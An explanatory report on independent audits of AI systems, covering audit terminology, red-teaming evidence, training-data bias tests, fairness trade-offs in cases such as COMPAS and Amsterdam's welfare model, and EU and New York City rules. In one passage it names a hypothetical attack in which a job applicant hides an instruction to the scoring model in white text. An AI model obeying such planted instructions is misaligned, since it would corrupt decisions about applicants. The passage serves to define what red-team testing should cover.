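# Independent audits of AI systems for training-data bias, adversarial resilience and privacy

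## What an independent audit of an AI system is

An independent audit of an AI system is an examination by a body separate from both the company that built the system and the organisation that uses it. The auditor judges the system against stated requirements and reports a conclusion to people who could not easily check the system themselves. Accountants and food inspectors have long worked this way, but the practice is newer for AI. According to Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), the first law to require such audits dates from 2023, when New York City began making companies that use AI tools in hiring publish audit reports.

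People often cite a favourable audit as proof that the training data are free of systematic bias (error in a consistent direction for some group), that the tests against attackers were comprehensive, or that privacy protections held during simulations. These are different kinds of claim, and an audit that settles one may have no bearing on the others.

### A hiring tool, and what an auditor can see of it

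Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. An employer interviews the applicants with the highest scores. The company's training data were 100,000 old applications, each with a manager's rating of the applicant. A training program went through this data repeatedly, adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the tool's scores came close to the managers' ratings. The model is the weights together with the procedure for applying them to a new application. The system includes the model, the software that turns a PDF into text, and the cut-off score for an interview.

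An auditor with black-box access can only submit applications and read the scores. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and intermediate calculations. Sources differ on whether white-box access includes the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes them, while *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) classes them separately as "outside-the-box" information. Treating them separately is probably safer, because an auditor could inspect every weight in the hiring tool without seeing any of the 100,000 applications it was trained on.

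### The parts of an audit

Most of the vocabulary comes from accounting. ICAEW's *The five elements*, guidance from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes three parties to any such engagement. The practitioner is the auditor. The responsible party, or auditee, is accountable for what is being audited. In the hiring tool example, this is the software company. The intended users are the people who will read the report and rely on it, such as the employer or a city regulator. At least one intended user must be someone other than the responsible party.

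The auditor then needs criteria, the written requirements or claims against which to judge. ICAEW asks that they be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The tool selects women at no less than four-fifths of the rate at which it selects men" meets that standard, even if one disagrees with the threshold, while "The tool is fair" does not. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) found that the expectations in use range from loose ethical principles to exact numerical limits. A company that picks weak criteria can pass an honest audit. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, calls this "audit-washing", a term it takes from the legal scholars Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu.

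Evidence is whatever the auditor gathers to compare the system with the criteria, such as scores, records, documents and interviews. The conclusion is the result of that comparison. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces the general definition used in international standards, in which the aim is to find "the extent to which the audit criteria are fulfilled". So a conclusion is always relative to the criteria, and an auditor can conclude that the system only partly meets them.

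Assurance is how confident the auditor intends the reader to be in the conclusion. Accountants distinguish "reasonable" assurance from the weaker "limited" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI. They say a usable report gives the level of assurance, the scope of the audit, the reasoning behind the conclusion and the conditions under which the conclusion stays valid. Some writers use "assurance" for the activity instead. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses it to mean audits that cover both process and technology and emphasize improvement rather than blame.

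### Reviews, benchmarks, red teams and certificates

Several related activities are called audits. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) warns that loose terms let a company look diligent by pointing to some activity. Bogen proposes placing each activity on two scales, one for how narrowly the assessors have defined what they are checking and one for how independent they are of the company.

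An internal review ranks low in independence. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) calls it a first-party audit. If the employer tested the hiring tool before buying it, that would be a second-party audit, in which a customer checks a supplier. A third-party audit requires an outside body, such as a certifier or a regulator's inspector. The usual complaint about internal review is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, put it at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). But internal reviewers can examine a system before release, while there is still time to change it, and can see things that no outsider can.

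A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. For the hiring tool, it might be 1,000 sample applications that experienced recruiters have already ranked. Anyone, including the vendor, can run it and get a score. The score becomes audit evidence once an auditor relates it to a criterion and draws a conclusion from it.

In a red-team exercise, invited attackers look for failures in a system. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. The result is a list of the failures they found. An empty list is hard to interpret because the attackers had no criterion to measure the system against and stopped when they ran out of time or ideas.

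A certificate is a document that an organisation issues after an audit to attest that the auditee met some requirement. It states the verdict but usually not the reasoning. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, an American trade-union body, told NTIA that certifications generally establish only that a developer followed the guidelines it had promised to follow, which the developer or its industry had typically written. That is a bit sweeping for all certificates, but it shows why a buyer needs to see the list of requirements behind one.

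### Narrow and broad definitions

Specialists use "audit" in both a narrow and a broad sense. Brundage and colleagues use the narrow one for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work that verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors must have "deep, secure access to non-public information". In January 2026 they wrote that auditing in this sense did not yet exist, although they also counted the evaluation group METR's review of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels.

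Birhane and colleagues define an audit as any independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, done for the purpose of accountability, whether or not the auditor was invited. Using this definition, they collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist interviewed by Penn Engineering, says outsiders typically conduct AI audits without the company's consent. Metaxa traces the method to the 1960s, when social scientists tested whether American employers and lenders were obeying the new civil rights laws. An early computer case involved SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines developed in 1960. Rival airlines noticed their flights missing from its search results and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias".

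The two definitions classify the same work differently. Suppose a professor sends the hiring tool 5,000 invented applications without asking anyone. Birhane and colleagues would call this an audit. Brundage and colleagues would consider it a useful assessment but not an audit, because the professor saw only what the public could see. Now suppose the software company pays a firm to examine the tool and lets it into its offices. This is roughly what Brundage and colleagues mean by an audit, provided there are safeguards for the firm's independence. Birhane and colleagues would call the firm an *internal* auditor because it has a contract with the company it examines, and they put the "independent auditors" of the EU's Digital Services Act in the same class. They would even accept a team of the company's own employees as auditors, provided it was separate enough from the engineers.

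In the plain sense of "independent audit", a separate body reports a conclusion against stated criteria. This includes both the professor and the hired firm but excludes the employees. It still covers very different auditors, since the professor can publish anything but has seen little, while the firm has seen far more but wants to keep its client. Published research uses the term even more loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor and that fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. Over 66% were concepts or proposals. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini write in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that the bare statement that a product "has been audited" is difficult to verify.

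### What each of the three claims asserts

The claim that training data are free of systematic bias means that no kind of error in the data consistently favors or disfavors any group. One confirmed case therefore refutes it. For example, if the data include performance ratings in which managers scored women lower than men who did the same work equally well, the claim is false, even if the rest of the data are unbiased.

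Proving that the training data are free of bias is difficult because the list of things to look for is open-ended. The data themselves are finite, so an auditor with the file can count everything in it, which nobody can do with a model's future behaviour. But ten yes-or-no characteristics (female or not, over forty or not, and so on) already define 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups, since an auditor can require, exclude or ignore each characteristic. Many of those groups will contain too few of the 100,000 applicants for anyone to tell a consistent bias from chance. Some errors also leave no trace in the file, which contains the managers' ratings but no independent measure of how well people worked, and nothing about people whom an earlier filter removed.

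So the auditor of the hiring tool would need the records themselves, the group membership of the applicants (which the company may never have collected), an account of how the records were compiled, and an independent measure to check the ratings against. Black-box tests of the scores provide none of this. Even with this evidence, the auditor could conclude only that a search for certain errors, in certain groups, found none above a certain size. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety reasoning, and concluding from such a search that there are no errors at all would be an example.

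"The resilience tests were comprehensive" is a judgement on the testing rather than on the tool, and it could be true of a tool that failed every test. Testing is comprehensive only relative to some range of attacks, so the claim has no definite meaning until somebody decides what that range is. For the hiring tool, it might include an applicant who hides an instruction to the model in white text on a white page, or one who copies the job advertisement into the application word for word. Somebody would also have to decide whether it includes a dishonest employee of the vendor who alters the training data.

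The evidence that the adversarial testing was adequate is mostly documentation: which attackers the testers considered and what those attackers could do, which attacks they tried, how much skill and time they applied, and why they left other attacks out. A critic can object by naming a plausible attack that is missing from the list. The parties may disagree about whether that attack was plausible enough to include, and running the tool again will not settle the disagreement. Whether the tool withstood the attacks is a separate finding that needs its own results.

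"Privacy protections held during simulations" is a claim about a finite number of past trials. It is the easiest of the three claims to establish, because an auditor who watched the trials or trusts the logs can check it. But "simulation" could mean two things. In a simulated attack, testers play the attacker and try, for instance, to work out whether a named person's application was among the 100,000. In simulated use, the tool processes invented applicants while somebody watches for leaks. If the company also trained that copy of the tool on invented records, it held no real person's information to leak, and the result carries over to the real tool only as far as the invented records resemble real ones. Diakopoulos similarly notes that, in audits of online feeds, data donated by real people are better evidence than the experiences of simulated users. The auditor of the hiring tool would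 want to know which kind of simulation the company ran, which version the testers attacked, what they were trying to learn, how many attempts they made and what they counted as a success.

The reader of the report, of course, wants to know about attempts that nobody has made yet. How far the clean trials support that inference is partly a matter of arithmetic. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works it out for harmful outputs from AI models, and the same sums apply to any series of roughly independent trials. Compare a worse hypothesis, on which each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, with a better one on which the probability is *p*/2. After *n* attempts without a success, the odds on the worse hypothesis change by the factor

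[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

Suppose the testers of the hiring tool made 520 attempts to extract an applicant's details, and all failed. If *p* is one in a hundred, the factor is about 0.07, and a reader who began at even odds should now give the worse hypothesis about a 7% chance, so the result is solid evidence against it. If *p* is one in a thousand, the factor is 0.77, and the same reader should still give it about a 44% chance. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence when the leak is rarer. No number of clean trials could show that the tool is unable to leak, but a single leak that the testers can reproduce is enough to show that it can.

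More attack attempts strengthen an audit's evidence, but better attackers strengthen it much faster. Kaur's calculation allows for attackers whose chance of success depends strongly on whether the protections are sound. For example, a team might break a leaky tool 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. One failed campaign by that team divides the odds that the tool is leaky by nine, which is about as much evidence as 4,400 failed attempts of the one-in-a-thousand kind.

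## What it means for training data to be free of systematic bias

Training data are free of systematic bias only if they avoid several different faults. A group may make up too small a share of the records, its members' records may be wrong more often than other people's, or apparently neutral details may reveal who belongs to it. Each fault needs its own test, and a dataset can do well on one and badly on another.

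### Four faults and their tests

A group is under-represented when it makes up a smaller share of the data than of a reference population, usually the people the system will be used on. If women sent 30% of the 100,000 old applications used to train the hiring tool but send 45% of applications today, the data under-represent them by 15 percentage points. The standard error of a 30% share in 100,000 records is about 0.15 points, so chance explains almost none of this gap, and any dispute will be about which population to compare with.

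Measurement bias occurs when the average error in a recorded quantity differs between groups. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) cites a well-known algorithm that predicted patients' future healthcare spending as a stand-in for their medical needs. White patients spend more on average than equally sick Black patients, so spending understates what Black patients need. To test for measurement bias, an auditor finds a second measure of the same thing, such as clinical records, and checks whether the gap between the two measures differs by group.

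Label bias is measurement bias in the label, the recorded answer that the model learns to reproduce. For the hiring tool, the label is the manager's rating. To test for label bias, the auditor can draw a random sample of applications from each group, hide the applicant's group and the original rating, and ask independent experts to rate the applications. If the managers' ratings are lower than the experts' by a wider margin for women than for men, the managers were biased against women relative to the experts.

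A proxy is a feature or combination of features that stands in for a protected trait such as sex or ethnicity. An auditor can compute a single feature's correlation with the trait. Combinations are harder to spot, so auditors train a second model to predict the trait from everything else in the data. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) proposed an early version of this test. It also proved a link between how well the features predict the trait and how unequally a classifier using those features could select the two groups. A common score for the second model is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

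Deleting gender from a dataset may achieve very little, because the remaining data can still reveal it. Isley and colleagues took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, left out gender, and used a standard text-embedding model to turn each applicant's CV, essays, letters and transcripts into roughly 1,000 numbers. A simple model could predict the applicant's gender from those numbers with an AUC of 99.6%.

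A proxy need not contain any error. It matters mainly because it lets a model learn the errors in the labels. To measure this, Isley and colleagues raised men's admission scores by an average of *b* points and lowered women's by the same amount, which put a prejudice of 2*b* into the labels. They also made a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of each application. For a model that learns the biased labels as well as its inputs allow, the average difference in predicted score between the two versions is

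baseline + 2*b* × *d*.

The baseline is the difference that would appear if the model had learned from the original scores. The term *d* is how much more likely the applicant is to be a man, judging by the inputs, when the application is in its male-presenting version. The estimate of *d* is 0.91, so a 2-point prejudice in the labels would add about 1.8 points to the model's own prejudice.

### Why more records do not correct wrong labels

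Suppose the old managers rejected 300 of 1,000 qualified applicants from one group, but only 100 of every 1,000 from outside it. The software company sees that it has too few records from the group and doubles them, using more decisions by the same managers. It should now expect 600 wrongful rejections among 2,000 qualified people, which is still an error rate of 30%. The standard error of that rate has fallen from about 1.4 percentage points to 1.0, so the model can learn the managers' mistake slightly more precisely.

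Relabelling would expose the mistake at far less cost. If independent experts identified 200 qualified people in each group, there would be about 60 rejections in one group and 20 in the other. The 95% margins of error would be roughly 6 and 4 percentage points, too small to explain a 20-point gap. The test's weakness is that the experts may share the managers' prejudice and confirm the old ratings.

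Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared under-representation and label bias experimentally. They used seven public datasets, five tabular and two of medical images, and in one of them they tested marital status as well as gender. To simulate under-representation, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To simulate label bias, they changed some or all of that group's good outcomes to bad ones. They did not change the test data, and they trained each model ten times.

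The main measure was the difference between the two groups in the true positive rate, the share of people with a good outcome whom the model correctly identifies. A gap of 0.08 means that this rate is 8 percentage points higher in the advantaged group. The last column of the table below gives the AUC for predicting the protected trait, where a higher AUC means stronger proxies.

| Dataset and trait | No added bias | Group removed from training | 20% of good labels flipped | All good labels flipped | Proxy AUC |
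|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Income, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Local crime rate, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Credit risk, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
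| Employment, ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Removing every woman from the income data did as much damage as flipping a fifth of the women's good labels. In most of the other datasets, removing the group hardly changed the gap or narrowed it. Flipping all the group's good labels greatly widened the gap wherever the proxies were strong. When the proxies are weak, the model can't easily distinguish the groups, so the wrong labels lower its predictions for both, which keeps the gap small but makes the model worse for everybody.

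Ceccon and colleagues also conclude that when labels are even mildly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. That seems too strong for the evidence. When a fifth of the labels were flipped, removing the group narrowed the average gap in six of the eight cases, but the change was more than twice its standard deviation only for marital status. The result may also depend on the datasets, since leaving out a group should harm it more if its features relate differently to the outcome. They warn against using the finding as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and recommend saving scarce, well-labelled records from disadvantaged groups for testing.

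### Searching for label bias without the right answers

Relabelling needs experts, and often nobody can say what the right label was. Ceccon and colleagues therefore propose a "data bias profile" of three numbers that an auditor can compute from the dataset alone. The measure of under-representation is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's, and the measure of proxies is the AUC in the last column above. The auditor measures label bias less directly, by training a model on the data and checking whether it separates good outcomes from bad ones more reliably for the advantaged group, both within each group and when comparing people across groups.

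When Ceccon and colleagues injected one fault at a time, the profile's number for that fault generally rose and the others stayed roughly flat, although the label-bias number barely moved on the reoffending data. The profile has no thresholds, so an auditor can use it to rank datasets but not to decide whether one passes. A high number can also reflect real differences between groups rather than corrupted data, and Ceccon and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell the two apart.

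In image segmentation, a model marks which pixels of a picture belong to an object, and the label is an outline that somebody drew. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, looked for individual labels that were probably wrong. They split the images into five parts and made predictions for each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no prediction came from a model trained on that image's label. Wherever a confident prediction differed from the recorded outline, they counted a suspected label error. They then compared the groups' rates of suspected errors, and whether the outlines tended to be too large or too small.

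A test of this method used 30,000 pictures of faces, with the outlines shrunk for a chosen share of the women. The men's outlines were left unchanged, and their suspected error rate stayed around 3%. The women's rate rose from 3.1% to 9.3% when a quarter of their outlines were shrunk and to 15.0% when half were, with the errors in the expected direction. The signal weakened when every woman's outline was shrunk, because the model had no correct outlines of women to learn from and learned to reproduce the shrunken ones. A search of this kind might therefore catch the bias if the old managers had marked down only some women, but it could largely miss a uniform penalty on all women.

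Checking the model's accuracy against the same labels can make a widening gap between groups appear to narrow. As the share of damaged outlines rose from a half to three quarters, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 11.4 points to 10.0 when measured against the recorded outlines, but grew from 5.5 points to 17.0 when measured against the original ones.

Results from real data are harder to interpret. In a set of 2,394 pictures of skin lesions, the suspected error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before anyone had tampered with the outlines. People may have drawn worse outlines on darker skin, or the edges may be harder for both people and models to detect. Such a method is probably best for choosing which records to send to experts first.

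### Unbiased by what standard?

All of these tests compare the data with a reference that somebody has to choose. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, argue that bias has meaning only relative to a defined goal or reference. Suppose women are 30% of the hiring tool's data, 45% of current applicants, half of the city's adults and 20% of people with the required licence. The data then under-represent women relative to applicants and the city's adults, but over-represent them relative to licence holders. A finding that the data are representative is therefore meaningful only if the auditor names the reference population.

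The choice matters at least as much for labels. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a study of age discrimination in hiring in which Sariola and colleagues adjusted the data to give the groups equal base rates, or equal shares of people with the favourable outcome. Models trained on the adjusted data looked fair by the usual measures. When the researchers corrected the label bias in the test data, a disparity of 10 percentage points remained, and in some conditions the apparent direction of discrimination reversed.

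Even with perfect labels, people would still disagree about what counts as equal treatment. The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that both findings were correct and that one followed from the other.

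The proof uses four quantities for each group. The base rate (*p*) is the share of people who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it does not rate high-risk.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool catches *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. These are the true positives. Since PPV is the true positives divided by everyone rated high-risk, there must be (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

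FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people, and in both groups 80% of those it flags as high-risk reoffend (PPV of 0.8) and it misses 20% of reoffenders (FNR of 0.2). If the first group's base rate is 0.5, the tool correctly flags 400 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 other people, or 20%. If the second group's base rate is 0.25, it correctly flags 200 of the 250 reoffenders and wrongly flags 50 of the 750 other people, or about 7%. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore three times as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group, even though no one was mislabelled and a high-risk rating is equally predictive in both groups.

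In the COMPAS data, the recidivism rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these base rates differ, an imperfect risk score with equal positive predictive value for both groups could not also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The recorded base rates may be inaccurate, and cleaner data could change them, but this would remove the conflict only if the corrected rates were equal.

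There are some ways around the result. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that a perfect predictor has no false positives in any group. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a setting where people change their behaviour in response to the rule, which lets a designer achieve both equal PPV and equal error rates. The most practical option is to accept near-equality. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites experiments in which small departures from strict equality made it possible to meet several criteria at once, and this was easier with better models.

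How much this helps depends on how far apart the base rates are. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that, for a score meant to estimate a probability, two differences between the groups must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. The first is the difference between their average scores, and the second is the difference in how far each group's average score misses its true base rate. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.25, the two must add up to at least 0.25, which is not small.

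An auditor can also bring the groups' error rates closer together by changing one group's cut-off score, but this can widen the gap in PPV. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a score that corresponds to the same probability in both groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common cut-off, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cut-off raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and brings its false negative rate close to the first group's. But the formula above implies that the second group's PPV falls from 68.5% to about 54%, while the first group's stays at 73.1%. Because of such trade-offs, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns against reporting only one measure.

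### From unbiased data to a fair system

The argument "the data are unbiased, so the system is fair" sounds like one step, but it needs at least these premises:

1. The records are correct and cover the right people.
2. A model trained on such records treats groups alike.
3. Treating groups alike, by the measure the developers chose, is fair.
4. What the developers measured before launch will still hold in use.
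5. If the model is fair, so is the system around it.

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud tests most of them. The city designed the model, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation, and gave reporters a large set of documents, code and results. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

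The premise about the records was doubtful from the start. The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, and admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation worthy" involved subjective judgement. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

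Even if the records had been perfect, the model could still have treated groups differently, because its inputs may leave out something that matters. Isley and colleagues found that, before they added any bias to the labels in their admissions data, their model scored the male-presenting version of an application 0.64 points lower on average (±0.56). They attribute this to text embeddings that missed some relevant qualities correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. Smart Check's 15 features included applicants' assets and number of past addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. Its first version was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The caseworkers leaned the other way on both sex and Dutch nationality, so it is hard to explain these differences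 as the model simply copying them.

The third premise depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

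The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row and harder on everyone else by the other three. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others were worth investigating by the city's labels, so Chouldechova's formula applies. The city chose the measure in the third row, reasoning that groups should bear the burden of wrongful investigations equally. That choice is defensible, but it is a moral and political one that the city could not have settled by inspecting the training data.

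The data team then reweighted the training data. Among applicants who were worth investigating, they gave more weight to people of Western nationality and less to people of non-Western nationality, and they did the opposite among the rest. This nearly removed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups, but it widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong and worsened the model's treatment of full-time parents relative to other applicants. Like the adjustment Sariola and colleagues studied, this technique brings the groups' apparent base rates closer together without checking whether any label is right.

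The fourth premise failed in the 2023 live pilot, when the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than intended and was no better than caseworkers at identifying those who warranted it. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low for the real population, but found no simple explanation for the reversed bias. Chance may have contributed to the reversal, given the size of the pilot.

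The published accounts also disagree about whether the model could be compared with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center, a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, leaving nothing to compare it with. In November 2023 the city ended the pilot and went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks this limit applies generally, because one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

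A process can also be unfair even when the model it uses is fair. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that uses another company's software to search for and shortlist candidates. The stages included staff discretion and employers' final decisions. Checking only the training data would not have revealed that unequal outcomes could arise from the way these stages interacted, or that the agency lacked key information about how the software matched people to jobs.

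Biased data remain a good reason to distrust a system, and correcting them removes one cause of unfairness. But an auditor also has to look at the system's results before concluding that it is fair. Auditors usually start with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

### Training data from the web

Amsterdam's 3,400 cases each concerned a known person and had a label, unlike the data behind a large language model. Maghool and Ceravolo say developers gather text, images and audio from Internet-scale sources and first train the model on material with few or no labels. Such a collection is too large for anyone to read in full, but an auditor with access can draw a random sample. The precision of the result depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the collection. If 10% of 10,000 randomly chosen pages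 are in Spanish, the share in the whole collection is between about 9.4% and 10.6%, with 95% confidence.

A random sample can miss rare material. If a certain slur doesn't appear in a sample of 10,000 pages, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of all pages contain it. In a collection of five billion pages, up to 1.5 million could still contain it. A keyword search of the entire collection would find more of this material, but only if it contains words that somebody thought to search for.

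Sampling works well for things visible on the page, such as language, date, source website, or how often "nurse" occurs near "she". It works poorly for the groups that matter in discrimination law, because most pages do not state their author's sex or ethnicity. The auditor also has no obvious reference population. The pages could be compared with everyone alive, everyone online or everyone who might use the model, and the auditor's findings would depend on the choice.

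Label bias also needs rethinking for language models, which first learn to predict the next word in a text. That word is a correct record of what somebody wrote, however prejudiced it was. An expert can judge whether the sentence is false or demeaning, but there is no true rating to restore. Later in training, developers usually fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples and on people's judgements of its answers. Those sets contain labels in the ordinary sense, so an auditor can relabel a sample and compare groups, as with the hiring tool. If the developer kept the pages it filtered out, the auditor can also sample them to check whether the filter removed one dialect or subject more often than others.

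### What the EU's AI Act asks of training data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text, including amendments up to July 2026. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant to the system's intended purpose, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's non-binding summary above the text makes the law sound stricter than it is, because it leaves out these qualifications and calls for data that are "representative, and free of errors".

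Developers must also examine the data for possible biases that are likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Other provisions cover where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what gaps remain. The duty to address the assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent" is perhaps the most useful for an auditor. Under it, Amsterdam would have had to defend the assumption that past investigators' judgements measure whether somebody deserves an investigation.

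Article 10 specifies no test, threshold or measure of fairness. Ceccon and colleagues complain that such rules leave developers unsure how to comply. But a fixed number would have been hard to justify for systems as different as a hiring tool and a medical scanner. A developer can comply with Article 10 while some bias remains, so an auditor's finding of compliance does not establish that the data is free of systematic bias. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also widens the permission to process sensitive personal data to detect bias.

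These duties do not apply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives the amended start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and decisions about public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

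## How bias audits measure outcomes

Legally required bias audits mostly examine a tool's decisions, not its training data. The best-documented example is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced since July 2023. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the auditor must calculate how often the tool favours people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor can do this without seeing the training data. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, notes that neither employers nor their auditors usually have direct access to those data, because most employers lease their tools from vendors.

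Outcomes support only weak conclusions about training data. Suppose the hiring tool selects women at 70% of the rate at which it selects men. The managers who rated the old applications may have marked women down, which would be label bias. But the software that reads PDFs could also be failing on a CV template that women use more often, or fewer of this year's female applicants may hold a licence the job requires. Any of these could produce the 70% figure, so it gives the auditor a reason to check the old ratings but does not show that they were wrong.

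Equal outcomes do not show that the training data are unbiased. If 120 of 200 female applicants and 100 of 200 male applicants are qualified, a tool that has learned to mark women down might select 100 people from each group, and the audit would show equal selection rates. A vendor can also adjust the model until the selection rates match without removing any biased ratings from the data.

### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

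A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. If the tool selects 90 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men, the rates are 45% and 50%. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.45/0.50 = 0.90 for women.

Some tools only produce a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the law uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) objects that employers set different cut-offs in practice. Suppose 95 of 200 women and 105 of 200 men score above the median. The ratio of women's scoring rate to men's is then 0.90. If the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 10 of them are women, 5% of women and 15% of men get an interview. That ratio is 0.33, but the published figure would still be 0.90.

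Readers usually compare impact ratios with 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines of 1978. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a low ratio may be able to show that its selection procedure measures something the job requires, and a high ratio does not rule out discrimination.

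Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. DCWP reminds employers that federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply.

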